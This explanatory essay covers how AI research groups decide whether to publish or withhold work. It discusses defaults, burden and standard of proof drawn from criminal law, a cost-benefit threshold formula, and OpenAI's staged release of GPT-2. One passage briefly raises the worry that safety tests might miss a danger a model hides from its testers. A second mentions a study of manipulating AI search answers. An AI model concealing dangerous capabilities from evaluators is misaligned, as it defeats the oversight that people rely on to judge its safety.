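# Deciding whether to publish or withhold AI research: defaults, reassessment and who decides

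## Why release decisions need a default

AI researchers have long posted their papers for anyone to read, often with the code and data. But some of this work could do serious harm if misused, and research groups sometimes withhold a result, delay it or share it with only a few people. The debate over when to do this reached the wider public in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text.

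*Releasing* research means making some or all of it available outside the group that produced it. *Withholding* it means not releasing it, or releasing it late, incomplete or only to chosen people. The two overlap, as when a group posts a paper but withholds its code. "Research" here covers papers, code, data, methods and trained models.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. A bank needs to know about such a weakness to replace the weak part, but a thief could use the same knowledge to read the bank's traffic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The companies told the US government before the public, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates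 of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

### What a group can release, when and to whom

That announcement fell between full release and silence, as many decisions do. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits the choice into content (what goes out), timing (when) and distribution (to whom).

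Researchers can publish an idea, a method detailed enough to follow, or the code and data others need to rebuild the system. They can also publish the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who holds them run and alter the model. Each helps different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, publication matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have found it alone. A strong scientific insight helps skilled groups that had just missed it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford the training.

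A group can sometimes separate the part of its research that helps defenders from the part that helps attackers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how outsiders can manipulate the answers of AI search tools, is a small example. The researchers published their measurements because they reasoned that defenders lacked this data and that sellers of such manipulation already knew the tricks. They withheld the templates that generate the manipulative content.

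*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists several options for timing a release. A group can fix a date in advance, wait for an event such as another team's replication, or set regular dates to reconsider. In a *staged release*, it puts out weaker or partial versions first and decides on the rest based on what happens. A group can also limit the audience through *managed access*, in which a named body vets applicants and gives withheld material only to those it approves.

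The same company can choose differently within a few months. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in full. One halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other sped up an attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, that had been reduced from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Anthropic had sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, and it released working code with the paper. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic ended the paper by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate effects in the real world. The December findings, which concern cryptography that people now rely on, came much closer to that case.

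### Released work cannot be recalled

A group can release a withheld result later, but it cannot take back a published one, because other people will already have copies and know the idea. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet. A capability moves in steps from theory to misuse that is cheap and proven, and each step is hard to reverse.

The asymmetry is clearest for model weights. Once a developer posts them, anyone can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. For models with dangerous abilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the result as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The asymmetry is weaker for a model that people can reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch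 it off, though users keep whatever they have already learned or made with it.

A group that withholds research can still publish it later, which is a good reason for caution when the possible harm from publishing is large and delay does little harm. But this doesn't make withholding the safe choice in every case, because the harm it causes often can't be undone. For example, a warning published in June doesn't help a bank that was robbed in March. Withheld research can also leak, and then the group can no longer choose whether to release it.

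### What withholding costs

The first drawback of withholding research is losing the good it would have done. For example, AISI says that openly available weights let users run a model privately and adapt it to their own tasks, and that some kinds of safety research require access to the weights.

Withholding also removes scrutiny, which can matter a great deal, as cryptography shows. The US standards body NIST publishes candidate schemes so that outsiders can attack them before anyone depends on them. One candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of such open attack. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, accepts caution in disclosing flaws that threaten systems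 in use but objects to slowing the research itself.

Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that reduced openness could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. It also invites *pretext*, which is citing safety as the reason for withholding research when the real motive is commercial or reputational advantage. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, listed this among the ways publication rules could go wrong. Commercial incentives can also favor release. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restricted access protects a laboratory's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, while open release can undercut a competitor and leave third parties to bear the harm from misuse.

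The last argument against withholding is that somebody else may publish the same thing anyway. On this view, the decision should depend on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing tools and information. Two companies found the December weaknesses separately, so a third might find them too. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding a model's weights may therefore delay public access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

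Commey put the point into a simple model, in which an actor without access to a withheld AI model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, by building one, stealing one or downloading a foreign one. The chance that the actor still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also how much an immediate release would have added to its chance of having the capability by then. Commey uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, chosen to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimated from data. At one year, release therefore adds 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders, so withholding has shut out a larger share of the defenders it was meant to protect than of the sophisticated attackers. But casual attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so release adds nearly the full 100 points for them, and the harm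 they do can outweigh the defenders' gain.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept part of the "others will do it" argument. They would take into account whether attackers would discover the knowledge themselves, because publication then adds less harm. But they would leave out the prediction that other researchers will publish, since every group could use it to justify publishing. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This reply is persuasive within a community that could adopt a shared rule, but weaker for a company whose rivals have already said they will publish.

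### Why weighing each case is not enough

None of these considerations wins in general, and judging each output on its merits without a default is hard because the merits are often unclear. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and found that each was best for some values of the inputs. Several of the inputs needed to choose between them, such as how long capable attackers need to find a substitute, have not been measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a wider "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

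There is also little time to decide. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes what happened to a separate set of Anthropic findings, on the lattice mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. The company shared them privately with several cryptographers in November 2026. On 26 November, the journal *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A new review group of cryptographers then put up a website promising a statement, which fed the rumours. Anthropic released the findings on 30 November, and the group reported no practical break of the standards in use. A panel that started deliberating when the *Nature* story appeared would have had four days before the release.

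Even when the arguments for and against publishing are balanced, a result is either released or withheld. If nobody acts, an unreleased result stays on the company's servers, so a company with no rule in practice withholds by default. A university department where every student expects to post a paper tends to release by default. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible. Computer security and locksmithing each had a default that was not chosen with the other field's problem in mind.

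Some fields state a default. US policy on nuclear weapons treats certain information as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the start and can be released only after formal evaluation. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) sets nearly the opposite default. It says research organisations should share what they learn as far as possible, but should generally not publish full technical details of a system they believe to be conscious, because others might copy and mistreat it.

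A default prejudges each case to a degree, and a badly chosen one will lead to the same mistake repeatedly. But people can see a stated default and argue about it, which is harder to do with a habit. Different kinds of output can also have different defaults.

### One finding under two defaults

Suppose a researcher at one of the two companies asks in mid-2027 to release the method behind the December weaknesses. By then about half the affected systems have moved to newer cryptography, and nobody knows whether a hostile state has found the method for itself.

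The *default* is what happens to an output if nobody makes a successful case for doing otherwise. Under a default of withholding, the method stays secret unless the researcher can show that release is safe enough. Under a default of release, it is published unless the security team can show that too many systems remain exposed. The *burden of proof* is the duty to make the case for departing from the default, so it falls on the researcher under the first rule and on the security team under the second. The *standard of proof* is how strong that case must be. It might be "more likely than not" or something close to certainty, depending on which mistake would do more harm. When the evidence is this mixed, neither side may be able to meet even a moderate standard, and then the default decides whether the method is published.

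It also matters who is able to meet the burden of proof. Outside cryptographers could hardly argue for releasing a method they have never seen. If the burden falls on them, the method will stay unpublished because nobody makes the case for release.

*Reassessment* means reviewing an earlier decision in response to a date, an event or new evidence named beforehand. Commey proposes that every release memorandum define what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights or a failure to deploy promised protections. For the December weaknesses, a natural trigger would be the end of the companies' own move to newer cryptography, which they plan for the first half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI named no date or event for reviewing their methods. Without one, a temporary secret can become permanent because nobody has a reason to review the decision.

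The *decision-maker* is the person or body that has the final say on whether to release an output. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they did not say who had the final say.

### The debate in 2019

Researchers had seen most of these problems by 2019, in the months after OpenAI's decision on GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote that the field would have to answer at least five questions about its publication norms:

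1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should a group use each of them?
3. What processes should govern the choice?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who or what should manage all this, and pay for it?

They worked out the first in some detail. They called the processes and institutions crucially important, but considered a detailed account of them beyond the paper's scope and left it to later work. They said these mattered because established procedures could give decisions legitimacy and stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

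The Partnership on AI had tried such a procedure that March, at a dinner it hosted with OpenAI. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented advance, with its paper, code, training data and trained model, in areas such as video generation or the automated detection of software flaws. A working group of the Partnership later ran the same exercise. Participants doubted that a review could stop publication permanently, since other laboratories might be close behind. They thought it more realistic to ask what defences a delay would allow. Several also said that news leaks can force a decision before an organisation is ready.

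After the dinner, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey, a sample that Leibowicz and colleagues called unscientific. Some thought openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be useful, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues did not report how many held each view. The consensus was that if the field was going to restrict openness at all, it should have common norms and review rules rather than leave each organisation to design its own.

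By 2025, researchers in at least one risky area of AI still had no common rules for release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Half released their code or prompts, and half withheld them. A shared rule applied to very different cases could produce that split, but it seems more likely that each team decided for itself.

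## What the criminal trial offers as a model, and where it fails

Criminal courts, like research groups deciding whether to publish, have to make decisions when the facts are unclear. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), most legal systems handle this with a burden of proof. Several other parts of a trial could also help research groups.

### The parts of a trial and their counterparts

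| Criminal justice | Release decision |
|---|---|
| Presumption of innocence | A default, such as release unless someone makes the case for withholding |
| Charge | A written claim that names the harm, who would cause it and how the release would help them |
| Burden of proof | The duty to make the case for departing from the default |
| Standard of proof | How strong that case must be |
| Independent tribunal | A decision-maker who gains nothing from either outcome |
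| Reasons | A written explanation, public where that is safe |
| Appeal | A second review by people who took no part in the first |
| Detention before trial | Temporary withholding while the review takes place |
| Parole hearing | Reassessment on a scheduled date |

The charge may be the part of a criminal trial most worth copying. A prosecutor has to name an offence, and can't ask a court to convict someone for being dangerous in general. "Someone could misuse this" is too vague a charge against a paper. A usable charge would be that extortion gangs who can't currently find flaws in hospital software could do so within a year of the release. The researchers can answer that, for instance by showing that the gangs already have equally good tools. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, lists questions that would help in drafting such a charge: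 who might suffer the harm, how large and how likely it is, how long it would last, and whether anyone could limit it afterwards. Crootof, a law professor, also asks what benefits society would lose if the work stayed secret, which is roughly what the defence would argue.

A court can detain a suspect before trial on weaker evidence than it needs to convict. Similarly, a reviewer could hold back a paper for a few weeks on a plausible suspicion. The hold needs an end date, because otherwise a weak suspicion could block publication indefinitely, just as a final decision to withhold the paper would.

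Applying the presumption of innocence to papers would mean presuming that they should be released, but the reason for the presumption doesn't apply to them. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, argues that the presumption is a commitment to treat an accused person as an innocent member of the community until a court convicts them. He says it isn't an estimate that most defendants are innocent, since jurors may well suspect that many are guilty. A paper isn't owed that respect, so a default of release needs other support, such as evidence that most papers in a field are harmless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes something closer to the opposite default, in which high-risk AI organisations would submit results to an authority before publication. It cites the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons and the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government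 block publication of patent applications that bear on national security.

Some legal systems split the burden of proof into a *burden of production*, the duty to bring forward evidence, and a *burden of persuasion*, the duty to convince the court. The split is useful when one side holds all the records. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes that once a copyright owner has made an initial showing against an AI developer, the developer should have to produce evidence about its training data, because nobody else has it. US patent law already has a similar rule for secret manufacturing processes. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) suggests testing for such imbalances by comparing each side's access to resources such as models, data, computing power and expertise.

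Splitting the burden of proof would help the outside cryptographers who want a secret method released but have never seen it. They would only have to give a specific reason the method matters to them, such as a system they need to repair. The company would then have to show why the method should stay secret.

For safety research that may be too hazardous to publish, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes counterparts to the tribunal and the appeal. A named committee applies set criteria, and a contested decision gets a fresh second review.

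### How strong the case should be

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan asked how sure a juror should be before convicting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* sets out the argument. A juror can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Let Di be the badness of convicting an innocent person, Dg the badness of acquitting a guilty one, and P the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting is the better choice when P × Dg is greater than (1 − P) × Di, which is the same as

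P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di).

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then Dg/Di is 1/10, and the juror should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

The same reasoning works for release. Let

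- p be the probability that releasing the output does serious harm,
- H be the size of that harm,
- B be the loss from withholding an output that would have been harmless, and
- q be the share of the harm that withholding averts.

Releasing has an expected loss of pH. Withholding has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, for the chance that the work was harmless, plus p(1 − q)H, for the harm that happens anyway. Withholding is therefore better when

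pH > (1 − p)B + p(1 − q)H,

which simplifies to

p > B / (B + qH).

Suppose the harm would be 50 times the loss from withholding harmless work (H = 50B), and withholding would avert all of it (q = 1). A group should then withhold its work if the probability of harm is above 1/51, or about 2%. A group that is 95% sure its work is harmless should withhold it, because the remaining 5% is above that threshold. No court would convict on a 5% chance of guilt. The standards differ only because criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake, while in this example the worse mistake is publishing harmful work.

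High stakes alone don't change the threshold. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often cite the high stakes to justify the strict standard of proof. A more serious crime makes a wrongful acquittal worse as well as a wrongful conviction, and if both harms grow in the same proportion, the balance between them doesn't change. Likewise, if B and H both double, the threshold for withholding stays the same.

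The threshold rises when withholding prevents less harm. In Commey's illustration, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model. To keep the numbers simple, suppose they need exactly one year, ordinary users never find a substitute, and both the harm and the benefit would be spread evenly over ten years. Withholding the model for all ten years then prevents only the first year's harm, so q = 0.1 and the threshold becomes 1/6, or about 17%.

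Withholding the model for one year averts the same tenth of the harm but loses only a tenth of B. The threshold is then 0.1B / (0.1B + 0.1H), which is 2% again. If p is 10%, the group should withhold the model for one year but not for ten. Measured in units of B, the expected loss is 5.0 for immediate release, 5.4 for ten years of withholding and about 4.6 for a one-year delay.

Release decisions are easier than trials in one way, because a research group has options between full publication and withholding. It can delay a paper or publish it without the code, and each option has its own threshold. A court, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence.

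The benefit of a delay also depends on how quickly defenders use it. Commey finds that giving selected defenders early access to a model gives them a head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose early access lasts six months, attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate, and defenders also finish deploying at random at a constant rate. The chance of a head start is about 74% if defenders need three months on average, and 32% if they need a year.

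The hardest input to estimate is usually p. If careful reviewers give estimates between 0.5% and 10%, a threshold of 2% falls inside that range, so the formula doesn't settle the case. In Kaplow's analysis of permission for future acts, the default matters only for breaking ties. That is correct if the decision-maker can assign a definite probability to each case. With estimates this vague, many cases will be close to ties, so the default will decide a lot of them.

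### Where the comparison breaks down

A criminal court judges a past act, while a research group has to forecast what other people will do. A closer legal parallel is the decision by a court or agency whether to allow a future act, for example when it licenses a driver or a nuclear plant. Kaplow shows that the strength of evidence needed to prohibit such an act could be almost any level, depending on the harm and the benefit. A driving examiner should want much more assurance about someone who will carry hazardous cargo than about someone applying for an ordinary licence. Similarly, a doctor might recommend a cheap and safe vitamin on a small chance that it helps, but would want near certainty before a dangerous cancer treatment. The licensing hearing is therefore a better guide to the standard of proof, though the trial remains useful as a model for procedure.

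Forecasts should also start from how common the harm is. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 papers in a field would do serious harm, and a reviewer flags nine of the ten but also 5% of the harmless papers. Of the about 509 flagged papers, fewer than 2% are harmful. Even with H = 50B and q = 1, a flag alone would not quite justify withholding a paper, though it would justify a closer look. Many lawyers dislike using base rates like this against a defendant. Kaplow thinks letting this discomfort shape the rules for future conduct would make those rules worse.

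The threshold formula also leaves out how people behave in anticipation of the decision. Kaplow gives the example of drug companies, which invest in research knowing that a regulator may refuse approval. A strict rule for AI papers could deter researchers from dangerous projects, but also from useful ones.

The evidence may also be dangerous. In an open trial, both sides see the evidence and the public can watch. But the best proof that an attack method works may be a working copy of it. A small panel can examine the copy in private, but outsiders then can't check the verdict, and the published reasons may have to omit the decisive fact. Navaie proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" to balance openness against hazards and commercial secrets. The ladder allows partial disclosure, though it can't make the most dangerous details safe to publish.

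In a criminal trial, a prosecutor acts for the public and a defence lawyer acts for the accused. In a company's internal review, everyone may work for the company. Nobody represents the people an attacker would rob, or the patients who would have benefited from the research. Crootof warns that political and market incentives can favour immediate, concentrated benefits over distant, widely spread risks. A company could assign one reviewer to argue for release and another to argue for withholding. This would probably improve the discussion, but both reviewers would still depend on the same employer.

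*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety frameworks can make the accused the judge, because the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. Tribe identified a related danger in Kaplan's approach, which is that a juror who hopes the defendant is guilty may read the evidence to fit that hope and may also settle for a lower standard of proof. A developer who hopes a model is safe faces the same temptation and also has money at stake. Fixing the standard before anyone has seen the results would stop the developer from lowering it, but not from reading the results to fit its hopes.

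Criminal courts have a strict standard of proof partly because governments can abuse prosecutions. Kaplow suggests that this explains "beyond a reasonable doubt" better than the usual argument about high stakes, since a government can turn its full resources on a political opponent and may even fabricate evidence. A company could similarly give a false reason for withholding or publishing research, which is a reason to demand a stronger case for whichever choice it profits from.

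Finally, courts lean towards acquittal because a wrongful conviction can take years of someone's life that no appeal can restore. In research, the irreversible step is release, so Blackstone's ratio favours the wrong decision for the most dangerous outputs. It can still suit ordinary papers. If the harm prevented by withholding is only a tenth of the benefit lost, the formula gives a threshold of 91%, the same as Blackstone's.

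### Whether to use numbers at all

Tribe opposed most uses of probability in trials, including Kaplan's formula. In one example, a juror gives a value of 1 to convicting a guilty person, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent one, 1/2 to acquitting a guilty one and 0 to convicting an innocent one. Under the formula, the juror should convict if the probability of guilt is above 4/7, or about 57%. Most people would find that much too low, but Tribe's main objections were to the method.

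One was moral. All courts convict some innocent people by mistake, but Tribe thought that a jury that tries to be certain and sometimes fails is very different from one that says, "there is a 1 in 20 chance that you are innocent, and we accept it". The second jury knowingly sacrifices the defendant's rights to the interests of others. Tribe also feared that explicit numbers would undermine a trial's role in expressing society's values.

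Tribe also had practical objections. The formula assigns value only to outcomes, but people also care how a court reached its verdict, and a wrongful conviction after a fair trial is different from a lynching. Factors that are easy to measure tend to crowd out those that are hard to measure. And lawmakers, rather than individual jurors, should set the standard for the whole system, after asking how many innocent people courts would convict under a given standard and how it would affect crime.

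The moral objection has much less force for research. Withholding a paper doesn't condemn anyone, although it can damage a student's career. Tribe aimed the argument mainly at serious criminal cases, and allowed in a footnote that highly technical disputes might call for more emphasis on accuracy and less on ritual. Tribe thought mathematics suits a decision best when the options matter only as means to agreed ends. Release decisions are closer to that than trials are, but not entirely, because many researchers value open inquiry for its own sake.

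The objection about who sets the standard is right. To address it, a field or institution could set thresholds in advance for broad types of output, using rough values of H and B. Reviewers would then estimate only p and q in each case.

The worry about crowding out also applies, because a company can count the subscriptions it would lose by publishing a model's weights but not the victims of an attack that has never happened. The formula is therefore more useful for checking whether decisions are consistent than for making them. If a group withheld one paper at an estimated risk of 1% and released another at 10%, it should be able to say which of the other inputs differed.

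### Asking developers to prove safety

In April 2023, AI researchers and others argued online about a version of this question for models rather than papers. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected to treating a model as safe if outside testers had failed to find a danger. Akash wanted developers to have to show a government body that their models were safe, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Akash gave three reasons. The possible harm, up to the destruction of humanity, was far larger than the benefit of having safe AI a few years sooner. Tests might miss the danger, especially if a model hid it. And developers had more money, expertise and access than the testers.

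In the discussion that followed, Akash described the standard as showing "beyond-a-reasonable-doubt" that a model is safe. One commenter replied that, read literally, this would ban all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Under a looser reading, regulators might demand a 6,000-page filing that only large companies could produce, or proof of something too narrow, such as that the model never outputs a racial slur. Other participants worried that strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let less responsible ones get ahead. Others pointed out that the US drug regulator had sometimes kept safe and effective medicines off the market.

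Another commenter agreed with Akash but suggested the phrase "burden of evidence". In practice, a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into attacking its own model and found no problems.

The objection about a ban is strong, but it applies only to the standard of proof. It may still be right for developers to bear the burden under a standard they can meet. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is also a poor phrase to borrow, because it comes from a setting with different stakes. It could be impossible to meet if it means proof, and too lax if it means a probability. Blackstone's 91%, applied to safety, would allow a 9% chance of serious harm, which is over four times the 2% threshold for a case where H = 50B and q = 1.

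The idea that developers should bear the burden of proof has gained support since then. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that this is already the rule in high-risk industries with mature safety practices. A US government report, NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), said that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some European rules now require companies to give their reasons for deploying a system. Developers can also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The same paper calls it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

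Navaie agrees that the burden should be "sharply asymmetric and precautionary" for claims that an AI system is safe, but accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might do. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think AI can adopt a similar numerical target, because the field lacks the accident records, well-defined types of failure and stable conditions needed to make one meaningful. Navaie would instead require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

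Developers can also meet a burden of evidence with evidence that nobody else has checked. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. This was a small pilot and Navaie coded the papers alone, but it suggests independent checking is uncommon.

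The broadest objection to all such rules is that strong precaution leads to paralysis. Crootof accepts that no one can accurately predict how people will misuse AI, and that this and the permanence of publication favour withholding. But a strict enough rule becomes a "paralyzing principle" that holds back useful technology. In the formula, if H is a million times B and q is 1, the threshold is about one in a million. Reviewers can't show that a paper's risk is below that, so they would have to withhold almost everything.

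Strong precaution can also forbid both publishing and withholding, because it prohibits any choice that could lead to disaster. With the December cryptographic findings, for example, either choice could put banks at risk. A decision-maker has to compare the two risks, and when H is very large on one side, it is often very large on the other too, because research that could help attackers may also help prevent the same catastrophe.

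Requiring a specific charge would limit the paralysis. Reviewers could withhold a paper only after someone had described how its release would lead to the disaster, which would give the researchers a claim they could try to rebut. But this requirement would miss real dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A short delay can offer some protection against those by giving more people time to look for a problem before the release becomes permanent.

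## GPT-2: release in stages, 2019

OpenAI tried a delay of this kind in 2019. Its new model, GPT-2, had been trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, so it could continue any passage a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion *parameters* (the numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story featuring an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. It often needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

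OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and released a technical paper and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security that fits awkwardly here because there was no flaw to fix.

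The staged release broke with the field's habit of openness. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, wrote there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that no AI laboratory had previously withheld its software in the name of safety.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

Shevlane gives the fullest account of the decision in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described staff trying out the model during 2018. Some told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the new year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Brexit, and colleagues who saw the samples became more worried.

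The decision was a response to possible misuse, but Cameron said it was also symbolic, because staff expected AI to progress quickly and thought publication norms had to start changing years before new ones were badly needed. Competition affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers working on a related model listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that somebody else would soon publish such a system in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the debate first.

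If OpenAI staged the release to prevent misuse, its success depends on how long it kept the capability from people who would have abused it, whereas if the aim was to practise, success depends on whether the field learned how to make release decisions.

### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The larger models could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
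| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first model, but many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Readers find the text convincing and detection is hard, but other groups have also held back |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the last model, with no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

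In February OpenAI said it would publicly discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release the larger models. In May it announced a plan for a staged release and listed what it had considered before publishing the second model, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, signs of use in the real world, and demand for beneficial uses. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each factor, or what result would have stopped the release.

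By August, OpenAI had also given four selected outside groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

### What OpenAI found

The Cornell researchers had people select good samples of GPT-2's writing, as a disinformation team might, and showed these to readers. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI said such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

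By November the Cornell team had scored three sizes of GPT-2 for credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model released in May got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model released in August got 6.72, and the full model got 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, since OpenAI could not take back the August model. But it also shows a weakness of releasing in stages, because each release raises the baseline for the next comparison and a developer can reach a risky model through several steps that each look small. Most of the 0.84-point increase from the May model to the full one came with the August release.

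The results on detection were worse. In August, OpenAI said a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said wasn't good enough to use alone. If 1% of the posts on a website are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones. About 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written, compared with about 9% if the detector were 99.9% accurate.

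The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Not finding these is fairly weak evidence of safety, because a competent disinformation campaign would try to hide its tools, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The public also had access only to the smaller models at that point, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable.

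### Whether the findings changed anything

In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. Middlebury's result looks like the kind of finding it meant. OpenAI released the model anyway, and since it had never said how bad a finding would have to be to change the plan, nobody could show that it had broken its own rule. OpenAI had also named a detection accuracy that defenders would need, but did not make the release depend on reaching it.

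None of the published findings visibly delayed a stage. The credibility scores counted in favour of the last stage, though it is hard to know whether higher scores would have stopped it. Other groups' work seems to have mattered more. OpenAI said in May that the spread of replications had informed its choice. In November it said that, although larger models had come out since August, it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case. But Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the prevalence of similar models had contributed to the final decision.

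### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many machine-learning researchers were hostile to the decision, while people in AI policy largely welcomed it, according to a review of the year by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Zhang argued that OpenAI hadn't shown GPT-2 to be dangerous. The published stories contradicted themselves even though they were hand-picked, and one called single-horned unicorns "four-horned". Zhang didn't think an attacker could use any of the samples directly. One of GPT-2's creators then pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong raw samples. In a correction, Zhang accepted that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories, which weakened the argument somewhat.

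Zhang also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against tools used to deceive people. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done limited damage because everyone knows about it. On this view, wide access to GPT-2 would have taught people to distrust what they read. But a reader who knows that fake comments exist still can't tell which comments are fake, and general distrust hurts honest writers.

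Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before researchers could examine the model, and it was raising money as it moved away from being a nonprofit. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly avoid this suspicion, because to justify withholding a model it has to say the model can do something new, and researchers hear that as a claim to credit. The interviews suggest that the worry inside OpenAI was sincere, though they come largely from people with a reason to present it that way.

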